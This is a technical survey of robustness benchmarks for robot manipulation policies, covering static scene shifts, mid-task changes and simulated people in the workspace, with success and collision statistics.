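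A fault in the released test program makes some of the published totals hard to compare. According to *La-JEPA* (2026), the program appends the settings of the change to the instruction in 8,493 of the 10,030 variants. An instruction to put soup in a basket can end in a string such as "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0", so most variants test a garbled instruction as well as the intended change. Correcting the instructions raised the score of one world-action model, Fast-WAM, by 19.3 points, while the scores of policies built on vision-language models changed by at most 1.4 points. The fault may partly account for any table that ranks world-action models below vision-language-action models on this benchmark.

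### Repeating a memorised movement

*LIBERO-PRO* contains the clearest evidence that some policies replay what they learned. In one task, the robot should put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the testers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before. The testers also moved the target by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. The policies could adjust to small displacements, so they were not replaying a fixed recording, but they searched for the target only near its learned position.

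π0.5 succeeded in about 96% of episodes with reworded instructions or restyled objects, but in 20.8% when objects had swapped places. It succeeded in only 0.75% when the instruction called for a different task in the same scene. The two high scores are weak evidence of understanding, because the remembered movement is still correct when only the wording or the colours change. The last score measures whether the policy follows instructions and is not a test of distribution shift in the strict sense, since the task itself has changed.

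Later systems do much better on the two hard changes. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average success rate of 45.0% across both for its own policy, compared with 11.0% for π0.5. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model that succeeds in 57.4% of episodes with a different task and 57.5% with swapped positions, though it trails π0.5 on reworded instructions and restyled objects. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra planned the robot's movements and succeeded in about 98% of episodes. It had a tool for converting image points into positions in the scene, but it did not get the objects' locations from the simulator. Since it succeeded so often, VLAs cannot be failing because the altered scenes are impossible.

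### Stronger changes and earlier failures

Testing each factor at only one strength can mislead, because the result may depend on the strength the tester chose. Wang and colleagues therefore tested four factors at three strengths each, which they fixed before running the policy. The policy, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 73.8% of 80 ordinary episodes. The table gives the drop in success in percentage points.

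| Change (levels 1 / 2 / 3) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 80 / 60 / 40% of normal | 1.2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Outside camera turned by up to 2 / 6 / 10° | 0.0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Robot base displaced, typically by 2 / 5 / 10 cm, and turned | 7.5 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Blur with a filter width of 1 / 2 / 4 | 18.8 | 51.3 | 73.8 |

Under the strongest blur, success fell to 0, but Wang and colleagues did not check whether the task was still possible from those images. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, applied a blur of width 0.5 to the images given to π0.5 and measured no loss. The policies and simulators differ, but the results show why "robust to blur" means little unless the tester states how strong the blur was.

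Larger changes do not always lower success more. Camera changes lowered it less at level 3 than at level 2, although the difference is four episodes out of 80 and may be chance. Results on single tasks were also irregular. When the robot's base moved, success at soaking a pan fell by 5, 20 and 5 points as the change grew larger.

A policy can be sensitive to a change even when its average success rate does not drop. Turning the camera by up to 2° changed the outcome in eight of the 80 pairs, but the average stayed the same because four successes became failures and four failures became successes.

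Wang and colleagues also split each task into two or three subgoals and recorded the first one the robot did not reach. They looked at the episodes that a change had turned from success to failure. At the strongest blur, all 59 of these episodes failed before the first subgoal was reached. The level 2 camera change and the level 1 blur each lowered success by 18.8 points, but 4 of the 21 camera failures (19.0%) came before the first subgoal, compared with 8 of the 22 blur failures (36.4%). With so few episodes, this difference is tentative. Recording where in a task the robot fails is useful near people, because an arm that fails late may already be holding a pan of water.

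### Which factors matter most?

Testing one factor at a time requires many episodes if every setting needs its own success rate. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, instead randomised camera and object positions, recorded which episodes succeeded and worked backwards to the settings that successful episodes had in common. They used Bayes' rule:

p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) · p(θ)

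Here θ is a setting, such as how far a camera has moved, and p(θ) is how often the testers tried it. A neural network learns the left-hand side from the recorded episodes. If the testers try all settings equally often, the curve has the same shape as the success rate. A sharp peak at the normal position means success depends on keeping the setting close to normal, and a flat curve means the setting has little effect. The curve does not show how often the policy succeeds overall, because a policy that succeeds in 5% of episodes at every setting produces the same flat line as one that succeeds in 95%.

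Every policy analysed succeeded mostly when the wrist camera was close to its normal position. The outside camera's position mattered less. Success also peaked when objects were about half a metre from the robot, probably because the arm reaches that distance most easily.

The ordinary success rates for π0.5, measured on two simple tasks, show the same pattern. It succeeded in 60% of episodes with the wrist camera displaced, 85% with the outside camera displaced, 85–88% with new backgrounds or table surfaces and 90–100% under various lighting changes. Its success rate was 95% when object positions were randomised within 20 cm, but only 62.5% when they were randomised within 30 cm. But not all policies tolerate lighting changes. π0 succeeded in 70% of episodes in dim light and in none when the scene was overexposed.

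LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera, so a policy can score well on its camera test by relying on the wrist view. That reliance becomes a weakness if someone knocks the wrist camera or refits it slightly askew, and the benchmark doesn't test for this.

### Distractors, displaced targets and blocked reach

Testers use "clutter" for several different problems. Extra objects may distract the policy without getting in the way, the target may have moved, or objects may block the arm's route or cover the target.

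Five of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested did almost as well when unrelated distractors were added, but much worse when the target was moved. These policies may be going to the target's remembered position, which would explain both results, because a policy that does this doesn't need to tell the target from the objects around it. If so, low sensitivity to distractors on LIBERO is weak evidence that a policy can find an object.

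Distractors matter a lot in other tests, which make the target harder to find. *LENS* (2026) added extra copies of the target bowl to LIBERO's Spatial scenes, and π0.5's success rate fell from 85% to 50%. Guru and colleagues tested five policies in household scenes that none of the policies had trained on. The policies succeeded less than half as often with five or more objects close to the target as with none. In a sample of 200 scenes, nearly all of the decline came from the robot going for the wrong object. The policies were weak to begin with, and the best succeeded in only 18% of these episodes overall.

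Displaced targets are also a problem for some methods that help with other changes. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a policy that receives an example demonstration along with its instruction. On LIBERO-Plus, it scored 23.5 points higher than a similar policy when the camera moved, but only 0.1 points higher when the layout changed, because the positions in the example no longer matched the scene.

Li and colleagues studied blocked reach by placing 6 to 15 obstacles in the space the arm passes through in a normal demonstration. They counted a collision if an object other than the target moved by more than 1 cm or turned noticeably, or if the robot pressed on furniture with more than 10 N. The obstacles lowered π0.5's success only from 70% to 61%, but raised its collision rate from 12% to 32%. About one success in five involved a collision. Most of the harm appeared with six obstacles, the smallest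 number tested.

The policy in that comparison had trained on cluttered scenes as well as clear ones. To measure the effect of that training, Li and colleagues compared two further versions of π0.5, each trained on 8,000 demonstrations, on 12 of the tasks. The version trained only on clear scenes fell from 71% in clear scenes to 24% in cluttered ones. The version trained on half clear and half cluttered scenes fell from 78% to 50%. Unfamiliarity accounts for roughly 20 of the 47 points that the first version lost. The rest of the drop remains even when clutter is familiar, which suggests that steering around obstacles is hard in itself.

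If clutter hides the target, the robot may have to move other things first. In *CLARO* (2026), a program that grasped whatever part of the target it could see succeeded less than 5% of the time once 60% of the target was hidden. Guru and colleagues report success rates of at most 14% when something covered the target and 0% when it was inside a container such as a drawer. Their planning program could complete all of these tasks.

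### What one average hides

Policies with similar overall scores can fail under different conditions. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus, close to OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. With a new starting pose, Leap-VLA succeeds in 68.4% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 31.9%. Under changed lighting, Leap-VLA succeeds in 53.5% and OpenVLA-OFT in 88.7%. Leap-VLA would be the better choice for a windowless workshop where the arm starts from many poses, and OpenVLA-OFT for a sunlit kitchen where the arm always starts from the same pose.

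A policy with a higher total score may also do worse on some kinds of change. *X-World* (2026) attributes its policy's gain over a rival to "selective robustness", meaning that a large improvement on starting poses outweighed losses on camera views, backgrounds and image noise. The total also depends on how many variants of each kind are tested. LIBERO-Plus has about 50% more camera variants than background variants, a ratio unrelated to how often either change occurs in a home.

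Small differences in the total mean little. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated their evaluation in *DIVA* with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.43 points, about the size of the gap between Leap-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT.

LIBERO-Plus also divides its variants into five difficulty levels, but the levels depend on which policies existed in 2025. Level 5 contains the variants that none of four reference policies solved, but Leap-VLA solves 53.3% of them.

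### Training on the test's own changes

Developers can raise these scores by training on similar changes. Fei and colleagues built a training set of more than 20,000 successful episodes by replaying LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes. The set excluded the exact test settings, but its cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5°. After training on this set, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 67.9% to 79.5% overall and from 55.6% to 92.8% on camera views. The policy became robust mainly to the kinds of change it had trained on. It scored only 30.3% on new starting poses, which the training set did not include.

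*ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a stronger policy. Training on the same set added 5.3 points to a total of 86.7%, and the rise on camera views, from 58.1% to 95.4%, could account for the whole gain. Such a score is still useful if the robot will meet those particular changes. But it no longer indicates how the policy would respond to a change nobody thought to include, and finding that out is the main reason to run a robustness test. Some developers therefore leave policies trained on the set out of their comparisons, and *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) labels the one it includes.

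This training can also reduce success under ordinary conditions. In the camera experiments described above, adding LIBERO-Plus camera data raised success on changed views from 16.8% to 74.7% but lowered it on the ordinary view from 91.1% to 78.7%. Training on pairs of images that showed the same moment from two viewpoints avoided this loss, with 79.8% success on changed views and 93.6% on the ordinary one.

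Training on altered tasks may help a policy handle the same kinds of change in new tasks, but only for some kinds of change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 on altered versions of eight tasks and tested it on different tasks with the same kinds of change. The policy succeeded in 96.3% of episodes with an obstacle in the path and 91.7% with the robot in a changed state, but in only 20.8% with the camera's calibration altered.

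## What happens when the scene changes while the robot is acting?

A person beside a robot can change the scene mid-task, for instance by moving the cup the robot is reaching for or knocking its camera. In the two largest tests of such changes, every policy succeeded less often, with average drops of 11 to 33 percentage points. The size of the drop depends heavily on what changes. New lighting barely affects most policies, while moving the target often makes the attempt fail.

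### Why the timing matters

When the scene changes in mid-task, the robot may still have actions queued from an old image, which Zhang and colleagues call stale actions. A policy that executes Q actions before using a new image has between 0 and Q − 1 of them left when the change happens. If the change is equally likely at any point during those Q actions, the average is (Q − 1)/2. Zhang and colleagues recorded averages close to this, with 2.0 stale actions for π0.5, which executes 5 actions at a time, and 7.5 for Cosmos-Policy, which executes 16.

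The effect of a change also depends on where the robot is when it happens. If someone slides a cup away just before the gripper closes on it, the next image shows the gripper over an empty patch of table, which demonstrations of ordinary grasps rarely contain. If someone instead knocks the camera at that moment, the policy has only a short movement left to make with the unfamiliar view.

### Replaying identical actions

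Two runs of the same policy can drift apart before anything changes. A tester who runs one batch of episodes with an event and a separate batch without it therefore can't tell how much the event itself contributed. In LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues give both episodes of a pair the same history:

1. The testers fix a task, a starting state, an instruction and a random seed, and choose an event, such as moving the target.
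2. The policy attempts the task without the event, and the simulator records every action.
3. The simulator returns to the same starting state and replays those actions until the gripper first comes within 18 cm of a chosen object, usually just before a grasp.
4. The event happens. The robot works through its stale actions, and the policy then continues from new images until it succeeds or runs out of time.

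The success drop is the difference between the two success rates over all pairs.

The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight events. Their starting scenes come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, so even the undisturbed episodes contain unfamiliar conditions, and no policy succeeded in much more than 80% of them. The events lowered the success rates of the 14 policies by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, the best policy, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, and π0.5 fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. World-action models were not consistently better or worse than VLAs.

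In some episodes the gripper never came close enough to trigger the event. Depending on the policy, 3% to 12% of pairs ended without a new image after an event, mostly for this reason. Zhang and colleagues include these pairs in their results, so the published drops slightly understate the effect of an event that does occur.

### A small drop can hide a large loss

SmolVLA has the smallest drop of the 14 policies, at 11.0 points, but it is also the weakest. The table compares its 8,000 pairs with those of MolmoAct2.

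| Outcome of the pair | SmolVLA | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with and without the event | 916 | 5,091 |
| Success only without the event | 1,170 | 1,336 |
| Success only with the event | 287 | 264 |
| Failure in both | 5,627 | 1,309 |

Without an event, SmolVLA succeeded 2,086 times. With the event, 916 of those successes remained and 1,170 became failures, so SmolVLA lost 56.1% of its successes, the largest share of any policy. MolmoAct2 lost the smallest share, 20.8%, although its success rate dropped by 13.4 points, more than SmolVLA's. A policy that usually fails has a small drop because it has few successes to lose.

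The share lost can overstate how much harder the events made the tasks. MolmoAct2 failed without an event in 1,573 pairs, and in 264 of those, about 17%, it succeeded with one. The events were meant to make tasks harder, so many of these attempts were probably so close to both success and failure that any disturbance could change the outcome. The same must be true of some of the lost successes. But losses far outnumber gains for every policy, and an exact McNemar test, which compares those two counts, rules out chance as the explanation.

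### Moved targets and spoiled images do the most damage

The next table gives the drop for each event in percentage points, as the median and range over the 14 policies. A negative number means success rose.

| Event | Median drop | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Target moves | 40.7 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
| Camera shifts | 29.4 | −0.9 to 55.9 |
| Image becomes noisy and partly blocked | 27.0 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
| Destination moves | 24.8 | 13.8 to 52.4 |
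| Five distractors appear | 12.7 | 3.5 to 26.3 |
| Obstacle appears near the target | 4.4 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| Colours change | 2.6 | 0.0 to 24.4 |
| Lighting changes | 0.6 | −0.7 to 7.6 |

This order is similar to that in static tests, where displaced targets and moved cameras also hurt performance the most. Most of these policies would have appeared robust on a benchmark that changed only lighting and colour.

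The small drop for obstacles is weak evidence that the arms steered around them, because the benchmark doesn't record contact. In the static tests by Li and colleagues, obstacles raised π0.5's collision rate far more than they lowered its success rate.

Results also vary widely within one kind of event. Each event has two versions, which differ in settings such as direction or size, and π0.5's success after a camera shift differed by 35.6 points between them. The versions also use different scenes, so the settings may not explain the whole difference, but testing only one version of each event could easily have given a misleading score.

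### The same camera shift, early and late

Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate the difficulty of a new view from the effect of its timing, so they ran 1,000 camera cases three ways: with the ordinary view, with the camera already displaced in the first image, and with the same displacement introduced mid-task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Ordinary view | Displaced from the start | Displaced in mid-task |
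|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

All three policies did better when the camera moved later. For X-VLA and π0.5, most of the drop in performance comes from the displaced view itself, since it also occurs when that is the only view they get. X-VLA often failed to get near the object from the displaced view, so it helped to have approached the object before the camera moved.

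Some failures depend on the timing of the change. In 1,127 cases, a policy succeeded both with the ordinary view and with the camera displaced from the start, but in 84 of these it failed when the camera moved mid-task. Stale actions, planned before the camera moved, can't explain all 84 failures, because in 13 of them the policy received a new image immediately.

### Looking more often

If old images cause failures, taking new ones more often should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 800 pairs by changing how many actions four policies executed between images. The drop persisted at all 18 settings, ranging from 11.1 to 23.0 points.

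X-VLA did worse when it received images more often. With a new image every 16 actions, it succeeded in 60.4% of undisturbed episodes and 39.2% of those with an event. With a new image every 2 actions, the rates were 21.9% and 10.8%. The drop in success caused by events shrank from 21 to 11 percentage points only because the policy had become so poor at the undisturbed task. X-VLA also predicted shorter chunks at the shorter intervals, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of more frequent images.

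*LIBERO-Pro2.0* kept the length of the predicted chunk fixed, varied how much of it the robot executed before observing again, and also found no consistent benefit from observing more often. Across five policies and five difficult changes, average success was 21.6% when the robot executed whole chunks, 24.1% with half chunks and 19.2% with an eighth of each chunk. Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy did better with shorter intervals, while another policy did better with longer ones. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a later benchmark that tests policies with chunks of 1 to 30 actions, likewise describes the loss as persisting even with more frequent observation.

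None of these tests measures how soon the robot stops for a hand.

### When static and runtime tests disagree

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers 22 static shifts and 20 runtime changes. The runtime changes affect the robot as well as the scene, and include repeated commands, missing images and a dropped object. On eight tasks, 17 policies lost between 16.7 and 32.5 percentage points under the runtime changes, or 26.5 on average. High scores under ordinary conditions were a poor guide to performance under runtime changes. Fast-WAM scored higher than π0.5 under ordinary conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but lower under runtime changes (70.1% against 73.8%).

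Several kinds of change can be present from the start or happen while the robot is acting, and either version can be the harder one. LingBot-VA, a world-action model, succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the destination was in a new place from the start and 29.2% when it moved during the task. For camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of episodes when the change was present from the start and 60.8% when it happened during the task.

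Timing is only one possible cause of these differences. The destination moves after the robot has picked up the object, and some of the runtime camera movements are temporary. The three-way camera comparison by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence about timing because it uses the same lasting displacement in both cases.

LingBot-VA has the best runtime average, 81.8%, and succeeds in 92.5% of episodes with an obstacle on the route to the destination. But when the simulator moves the object from the gripper to a spot within reach on the table, as if the robot had dropped it, LingBot-VA succeeds in only about 1% of episodes. π0.5 succeeds in 65.3% of these dropped-object episodes but only 21.1% of the obstacle episodes.

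### Do policies use what the new images show?

To find out, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* froze the camera images just before the change, for about an eighth of the time the policy normally needs for the task. It then compared success with frozen and live images. Freezing can hurt even when nothing changes, so the measure subtracts that ordinary effect:

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

S₁ is the success rate with the runtime change, and S₀ is the rate without it. A positive G means that live images help more when the scene changes than when it doesn't, which is what we would expect if the policy uses them to adapt.

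Most values of G are negative, and the averages for five policies range from −4.1 to −19.8 points. A strongly negative G may mean only that the policy fails after the scene changes, whether its images are live or frozen. It doesn't show that live images are useless or harmful in general. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of episodes with live images and 0% with frozen ones, so live images helped a little. With no change, they raised its success from 45.6% to 97.1%, a gain of 51.5 points. G is therefore 5.4 − 51.5, or −46.1. Because success with frozen images can't fall below zero, a policy with the same 51.5-point gain and 5.4% live success after the change couldn't have a higher G.

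The separate success rates are more informative. After the object was dropped, π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of episodes with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones, so it evidently used the new images to find the object. With an obstacle on the route, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9.0% of episodes with live images and 50.0% with frozen ones. The cause is unclear. Seeing the obstacle may disrupt the policy, or the delay may help if the obstacle later goes away.

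Another experiment switched from the policy to a replay of actions from an undisturbed run after the scene changed. For π0.5, the replay never succeeded when the target had moved, while the policy succeeded in 50.4% of episodes. When the camera had moved, the replay succeeded in 98.8% of episodes and the policy in 16.3%. Moving the camera leaves the objects in place, so the original actions were still correct, but π0.5 deviated from them because the image had changed.

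Pausing the arm after the change raised average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of five policies. With the pause, Cosmos Policy scored 98.1% under 16 of the 20 changes. Identical scores under such different changes suggest that the disturbance was usually over before the arm resumed. If so, the experiment shows that waiting for a hand to withdraw helps, but it provides little evidence about how to cope with a lasting change.

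### Objects that keep moving

A policy has time to adjust after a single change to the scene, but not when an object keeps moving. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DOMINO, a simulated benchmark of 35 tasks with moving targets. The table gives success rates in percent for targets that move at a constant speed of up to 10 cm per second.

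| Policy | Trained and tested on still objects | Trained on still, tested on moving | Trained and tested on moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27.7 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.5 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| π0.5 | 44.8 | 7.5 | 9.6 |

Training on moving objects recovered only 2.1 of the 37.3 points that π0.5 lost, so unfamiliarity explains little of the loss. Fang and colleagues attribute the loss to the policies' reliance on a single current image, which doesn't show how fast an object is moving. Their own tests only partly support this explanation. Giving a policy a record of recent motion raised its success only from 10.9% to 11.7%. Also training it to predict the object's future appearance raised success to 17.2%. On less predictable paths, where the object abruptly changes speed or direction, success was 4.6% for that policy and 1.6% for π0.5 on a subset of ten tasks.

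A benchmark can also overrate slow policies if its simulator stops time while the policy computes. In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) let objects move during the computation, at up to 1 m/s. Their policy needs 0.226 seconds to produce a chunk of 20 actions, and the robot executes 25 actions per second. By the time the chunk is ready, the times for its first six actions have passed, and an object moving at 0.5 m/s has travelled 11 cm.

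DynamicVLA therefore discards those first actions and starts with the one meant for the present moment. It also begins computing the next chunk while the arm is still moving. With both measures it succeeded in 47.1% of 1,800 trials, compared with 30.3% with neither. The best of nine other policies trained on the same data reached 13.6%, so about half of DynamicVLA's advantage over that policy has other causes. One is probably speed, since a slower image encoder cut success to 28.9% even with both measures.

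After the robot discards late actions, the remaining ones are still based on an image about six steps old. A hand moving at 2.0 m/s, the speed that safety engineers assume, covers 45 cm in that time.

On physical robots, Xie and colleagues used a second robot arm to launch the objects, so that every policy faced comparable motion. They left out sudden pushes because they could not reproduce them reliably enough for a fair comparison. In simulation, DynamicVLA did worst on disturbances of this kind, with a 26.5% success rate.

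### What the events leave out about people

Many of these events resemble something a person might do. The table pairs some of the runtime changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* with such actions and gives π0.5's success rate under each change. Under nominal conditions, its success rate is 93.3%.

| Event | Comparable action by a person | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target moves | Shifting the object the robot wants | 50.4 |
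| Destination moves | Pulling the plate closer | 76.9 |
| Object blocks the destination | Putting something down there first | 19.8 |
| Something briefly hides the target | Reaching in front of the camera | 92.9 |
| Obstacle appears on the route | Resting an arm in the way | 21.1 |
| Camera moves | Knocking the camera | 16.3 |
| Robot's joints shift | Nudging the arm | 78.3 |
| Someone restates the instruction | Repeating a request | 94.2 |

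The test only partly resembles a person moving an object, because no person appears in the scene. When someone moves a cup, a hand enters the picture, grasps the cup and carries it to its new place. In LIBERO-MAX the cup moves there instantly. The policy gets no warning, which makes the test harder than the real event, but the robot also doesn't have to avoid a person's hand.

The simulator also times each event by the robot's progress, but a person may act at any moment, or may see the arm coming and pull back. People often change several things at once. When the destination moved and the robot also lost its object, π0.5 succeeded in 22.9% of episodes, compared with about 54% expected from its results on each change alone if their effects were independent.

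Both benchmarks keep the goal fixed, but a person may change their mind. *MotorMind* (2026) tested this with a general-purpose vision-language model controlling a robot. The system succeeded in 90% of trials when the target or destination moved during the task, but in 60% when the instruction changed.

As in LIBERO, the success rates in LIBERO-MAX and LIBERO-Pro2.0 include no penalty for contact, even when the obstacle the arm shoves aside represents someone's forearm. DOMINO's success rate has no contact penalty either, but it has a second score that takes off a fifth when the robot hits surrounding clutter.

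## What happens when a simulated person enters the workspace?

In LIBERO-MAX and LIBERO-Pro2.0, a cup slides across the table on its own. Several benchmarks from 2026 add an animated person, called an avatar, who moves the cup, blocks the robot's way or works beside it. Current policies do badly in these tests. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduced the RoboHD benchmark, in which four policies that had never trained with the avatar succeeded less than half as often when it was present. In Zhou and colleagues' HARP-Bench, the best of four policies succeeded in only 19% of episodes, even though all four had trained on demonstrations that included people.

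### How an avatar moves

*Habitat 3.0* simulates homes shared by people and robots (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023). A typical avatar has a skeleton of bones connected by rotating joints, with a skin stretched over it. The simulator uses the skeleton to set the pose and detect collisions, while the skin affects only the camera images. To walk, the avatar turns towards the next point on its route and repeats a short recording of a person taking one step with each foot. When the avatar picks something up, the simulator blends the nearest poses from a stored set, each with the hand in a different place, so that the hand moves in a straight line to the object. It then attaches the object to the hand.

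HARP-Bench works in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues cut motion-capture recordings into short clips and marked the frames at which a hand takes or releases an object. Software then adjusts the avatar's arm so that the hand reaches the object wherever it is. When an avatar opens a drawer, the simulator slides the drawer in time with the hand. The avatar therefore never fumbles, whereas the robot has to grasp and push objects under simulated physics.

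### When the avatar acts

Most of these benchmarks time the avatar's actions according to the robot's progress. In RoboHD, the avatar goes through five stages (idle, approach, wait, act and leave) and moves to the next when the robot does something specific, such as grasping an object or opening a door to a certain angle. In HARP-Bench, an avatar that interrupts the robot starts when the gripper nears the relevant object, while an avatar that helps with the task starts at a random moment early on.

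An avatar that waits for the robot can look unnatural if its recording simply freezes. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) addressed this in *Human-Robot Gym* by playing the recording slightly forwards and backwards around the moment at which the wait begins:

t_A = t_I + Σ υ_i · sin((t − t_I) · ω_i)

Here t is the current time, t_I is the start of the wait and t_A is the point in the recording that the simulator shows. The simulator draws the size υ_i and speed ω_i of each sine wave at random for every episode. The person sways a little until the robot reaches the required sub-goal, and then the recording continues.

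Timing disturbances by progress means that every policy faces them at a comparable stage of the task, provided it gets that far. A weak policy can look safe because a robot that never approaches the plate never encounters the person who would have moved it. Chen and colleagues limit this problem by calculating safety only over scenes that at least one of their methods can solve without the person. HRIBench, a third benchmark, instead schedules its disruptions in advance. Every policy faces the same disruptions, but a slow policy faces them at an earlier stage of the task than a fast one.

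Besides giving every policy a comparable scene, scripting the person's behavior lets testers run the same scene without the person and include situations that would be dangerous with a volunteer, such as handing over a kitchen knife. The simulation also stays fast enough to be practical. Adding an animated avatar slowed HARP-Bench's rendering from 203 to 90 frames per second, which is still more than four times real time. The main drawback of scripting is that it leaves out most of how people react to the robot. In RoboHD, avatars that block a route step aside when the robot comes within 0.5 m, but they do so for every robot, however it approaches.

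### How the simulator detects a touch

In HARP-Bench and RoboHD, the avatar has no solid body for the robot to bump into, so the simulator detects contact by geometry. RoboHD represents the person's body parts as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) and the robot's parts as boxes. If the shortest distance between any capsule and any box is zero or less, the simulator counts a contact and the episode fails. HARP-Bench similarly detects collisions from measured distances.

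RoboHD records whether the robot touched the person but not how hard, so its results can't be compared with the force limits in the safety standards. The boxes drawn around the robot's parts are somewhat larger than the parts, so RoboHD may count some near misses as contacts.

### Earlier benchmarks with people

Human-Robot Gym is one of three predecessors that tested other aspects of working with people. Its eight tasks include handovers and lifting a board with a person. In the published tests, the robots learned by trial and error from measured positions instead of camera images. A separate program called a safety shield repeatedly checked whether the robot could still stop in time and took over if it could not. For handovers, which require contact, the shield slowed the robot to 5 mm per second before any touch. The scores therefore measure how much a policy achieves under a shield and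 are little evidence of whether it would hit someone without one. The learned policies nearly always succeeded at picking and placing objects beside a person, but did not learn to take an object from a person or stack objects with one.

Human-Robot Gym also includes a small test of unfamiliar human movement. Thumm and colleagues had nine recordings of a person lifting an object with the robot. They trained on seven and tested on the other two, repeating this with five different splits. Success was only slightly lower on the unseen recordings, but all nine show the same task, so the test covers only small variations in how a person moves.

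In *Demonstrating HumanTHOR*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) had real people control the avatars through virtual-reality headsets. Eighteen participants had 90 seconds per trial to find an object in a simulated home and put it somewhere else. They succeeded in 63.8% of trials when working alone, 72.9% with a robot that explored the rooms and reported what it found, and 91.4% with a robot that already knew where everything was. Both robots only searched and sent messages, so the study provides no evidence about robot arms moving near people.

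*PARTNR*, by Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), is much larger, with 100,000 household tasks such as clearing the dishes from a room. A language model directs the robot by choosing skills such as "navigate" and "pick" from a list, and another usually directs the simulated partner. Two versions of the robot completed 73% and 70% of tasks with that partner, and 91% and 92% when real participants controlled the partner instead. Chang and colleagues explain that people adapted to the robot's mistakes, whereas the simulated partner could not recover from them.

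Real people scored highly with the robot, but they worked faster without it. A person working alone completed 93% of tasks in about 3,050 simulation steps, while a person working with the robot took between about 3,440 and 4,270. People can keep the success rate high by compensating for a robot's faults, which is one reason to test with avatars that do not compensate.

### HARP-Bench

HARP-Bench tests arm policies that act on camera images and instructions at a table. It has 37 task instances in four conditions, one for each of the ways in which people change a task:

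- Cueing (7 tasks): for example, the person carries a plate towards a closed microwave, so the robot should open the door.
- Contribution (10 tasks): for example, the person puts one of two shoes in a box and leaves the other to the robot.
- Interruption (10 tasks): the person picks up and inspects something the robot is about to grasp, then returns it.
- Co-presence (10 tasks): the person does unrelated work nearby.

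The last three conditions use the same ten underlying tasks, so testers can compare how different human behaviour affects, say, stacking bowls.

Zhou and colleagues first ran two scripted programs, the full-state expert and the no-intent expert. Both receive the exact positions of all the objects, but only the full-state expert also receives the person's position, what the person is doing and what the robot should do next. They then tested four learned policies: ACT, Diffusion Policy (which produces sequences of movements by gradually removing random noise), and the VLAs π0 and SmolVLA. The table gives success rates in percent, over 100 episodes per task.

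| Program or policy | Cueing | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-state expert | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| No-intent expert | 38 | 54 | 0 | 97 | 48 |
| π0 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 31 | 19 |
| ACT | 11 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 17 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| SmolVLA | 11 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The two experts differ only in what they know about the person, so the gap between 99% and 48% indicates how much that knowledge matters. It is essential in the interruption tasks, since a program that ignores the person almost never succeeds. The no-intent expert still succeeded in 97% of co-presence episodes, so the knowledge hardly matters there. A collision would have counted as a failure, so the person was seldom in that expert's way. Low scores for learned policies under co-presence are therefore weak evidence that they can't find a route around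 someone.

Scores also vary greatly between tasks. π0 stacked bowls in 93% of episodes when the person worked nearby, 32% when the person picked up a bowl to inspect it and 2% when the person stacked one of the bowls. No learned policy ever put an object in the person's hand or took a knife from the person, although the full-state expert did both every time.

### The most successful policy was not the safest

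π0 succeeded most often, but ACT collided least. The next table shows three measures of safety over all 37 tasks.

| Program or policy | Success (%) | Episodes with a collision (%) | Time within 10 cm of the person (%) | Average closest distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-state expert | 99 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 15.8 |
| No-intent expert | 48 | 29.9 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| π0 | 19 | 20.7 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| ACT | 10 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
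| Diffusion Policy | 9 | 17.4 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| SmolVLA | 6 | 21.4 | 9.3 | 10.4 |

ACT may collide less because it gets less done. In the interruption tasks, for instance, an arm that doesn't get near the right object doesn't trigger the simulated person. But this can't be the whole explanation, since SmolVLA succeeded even less often than ACT and collided the most.

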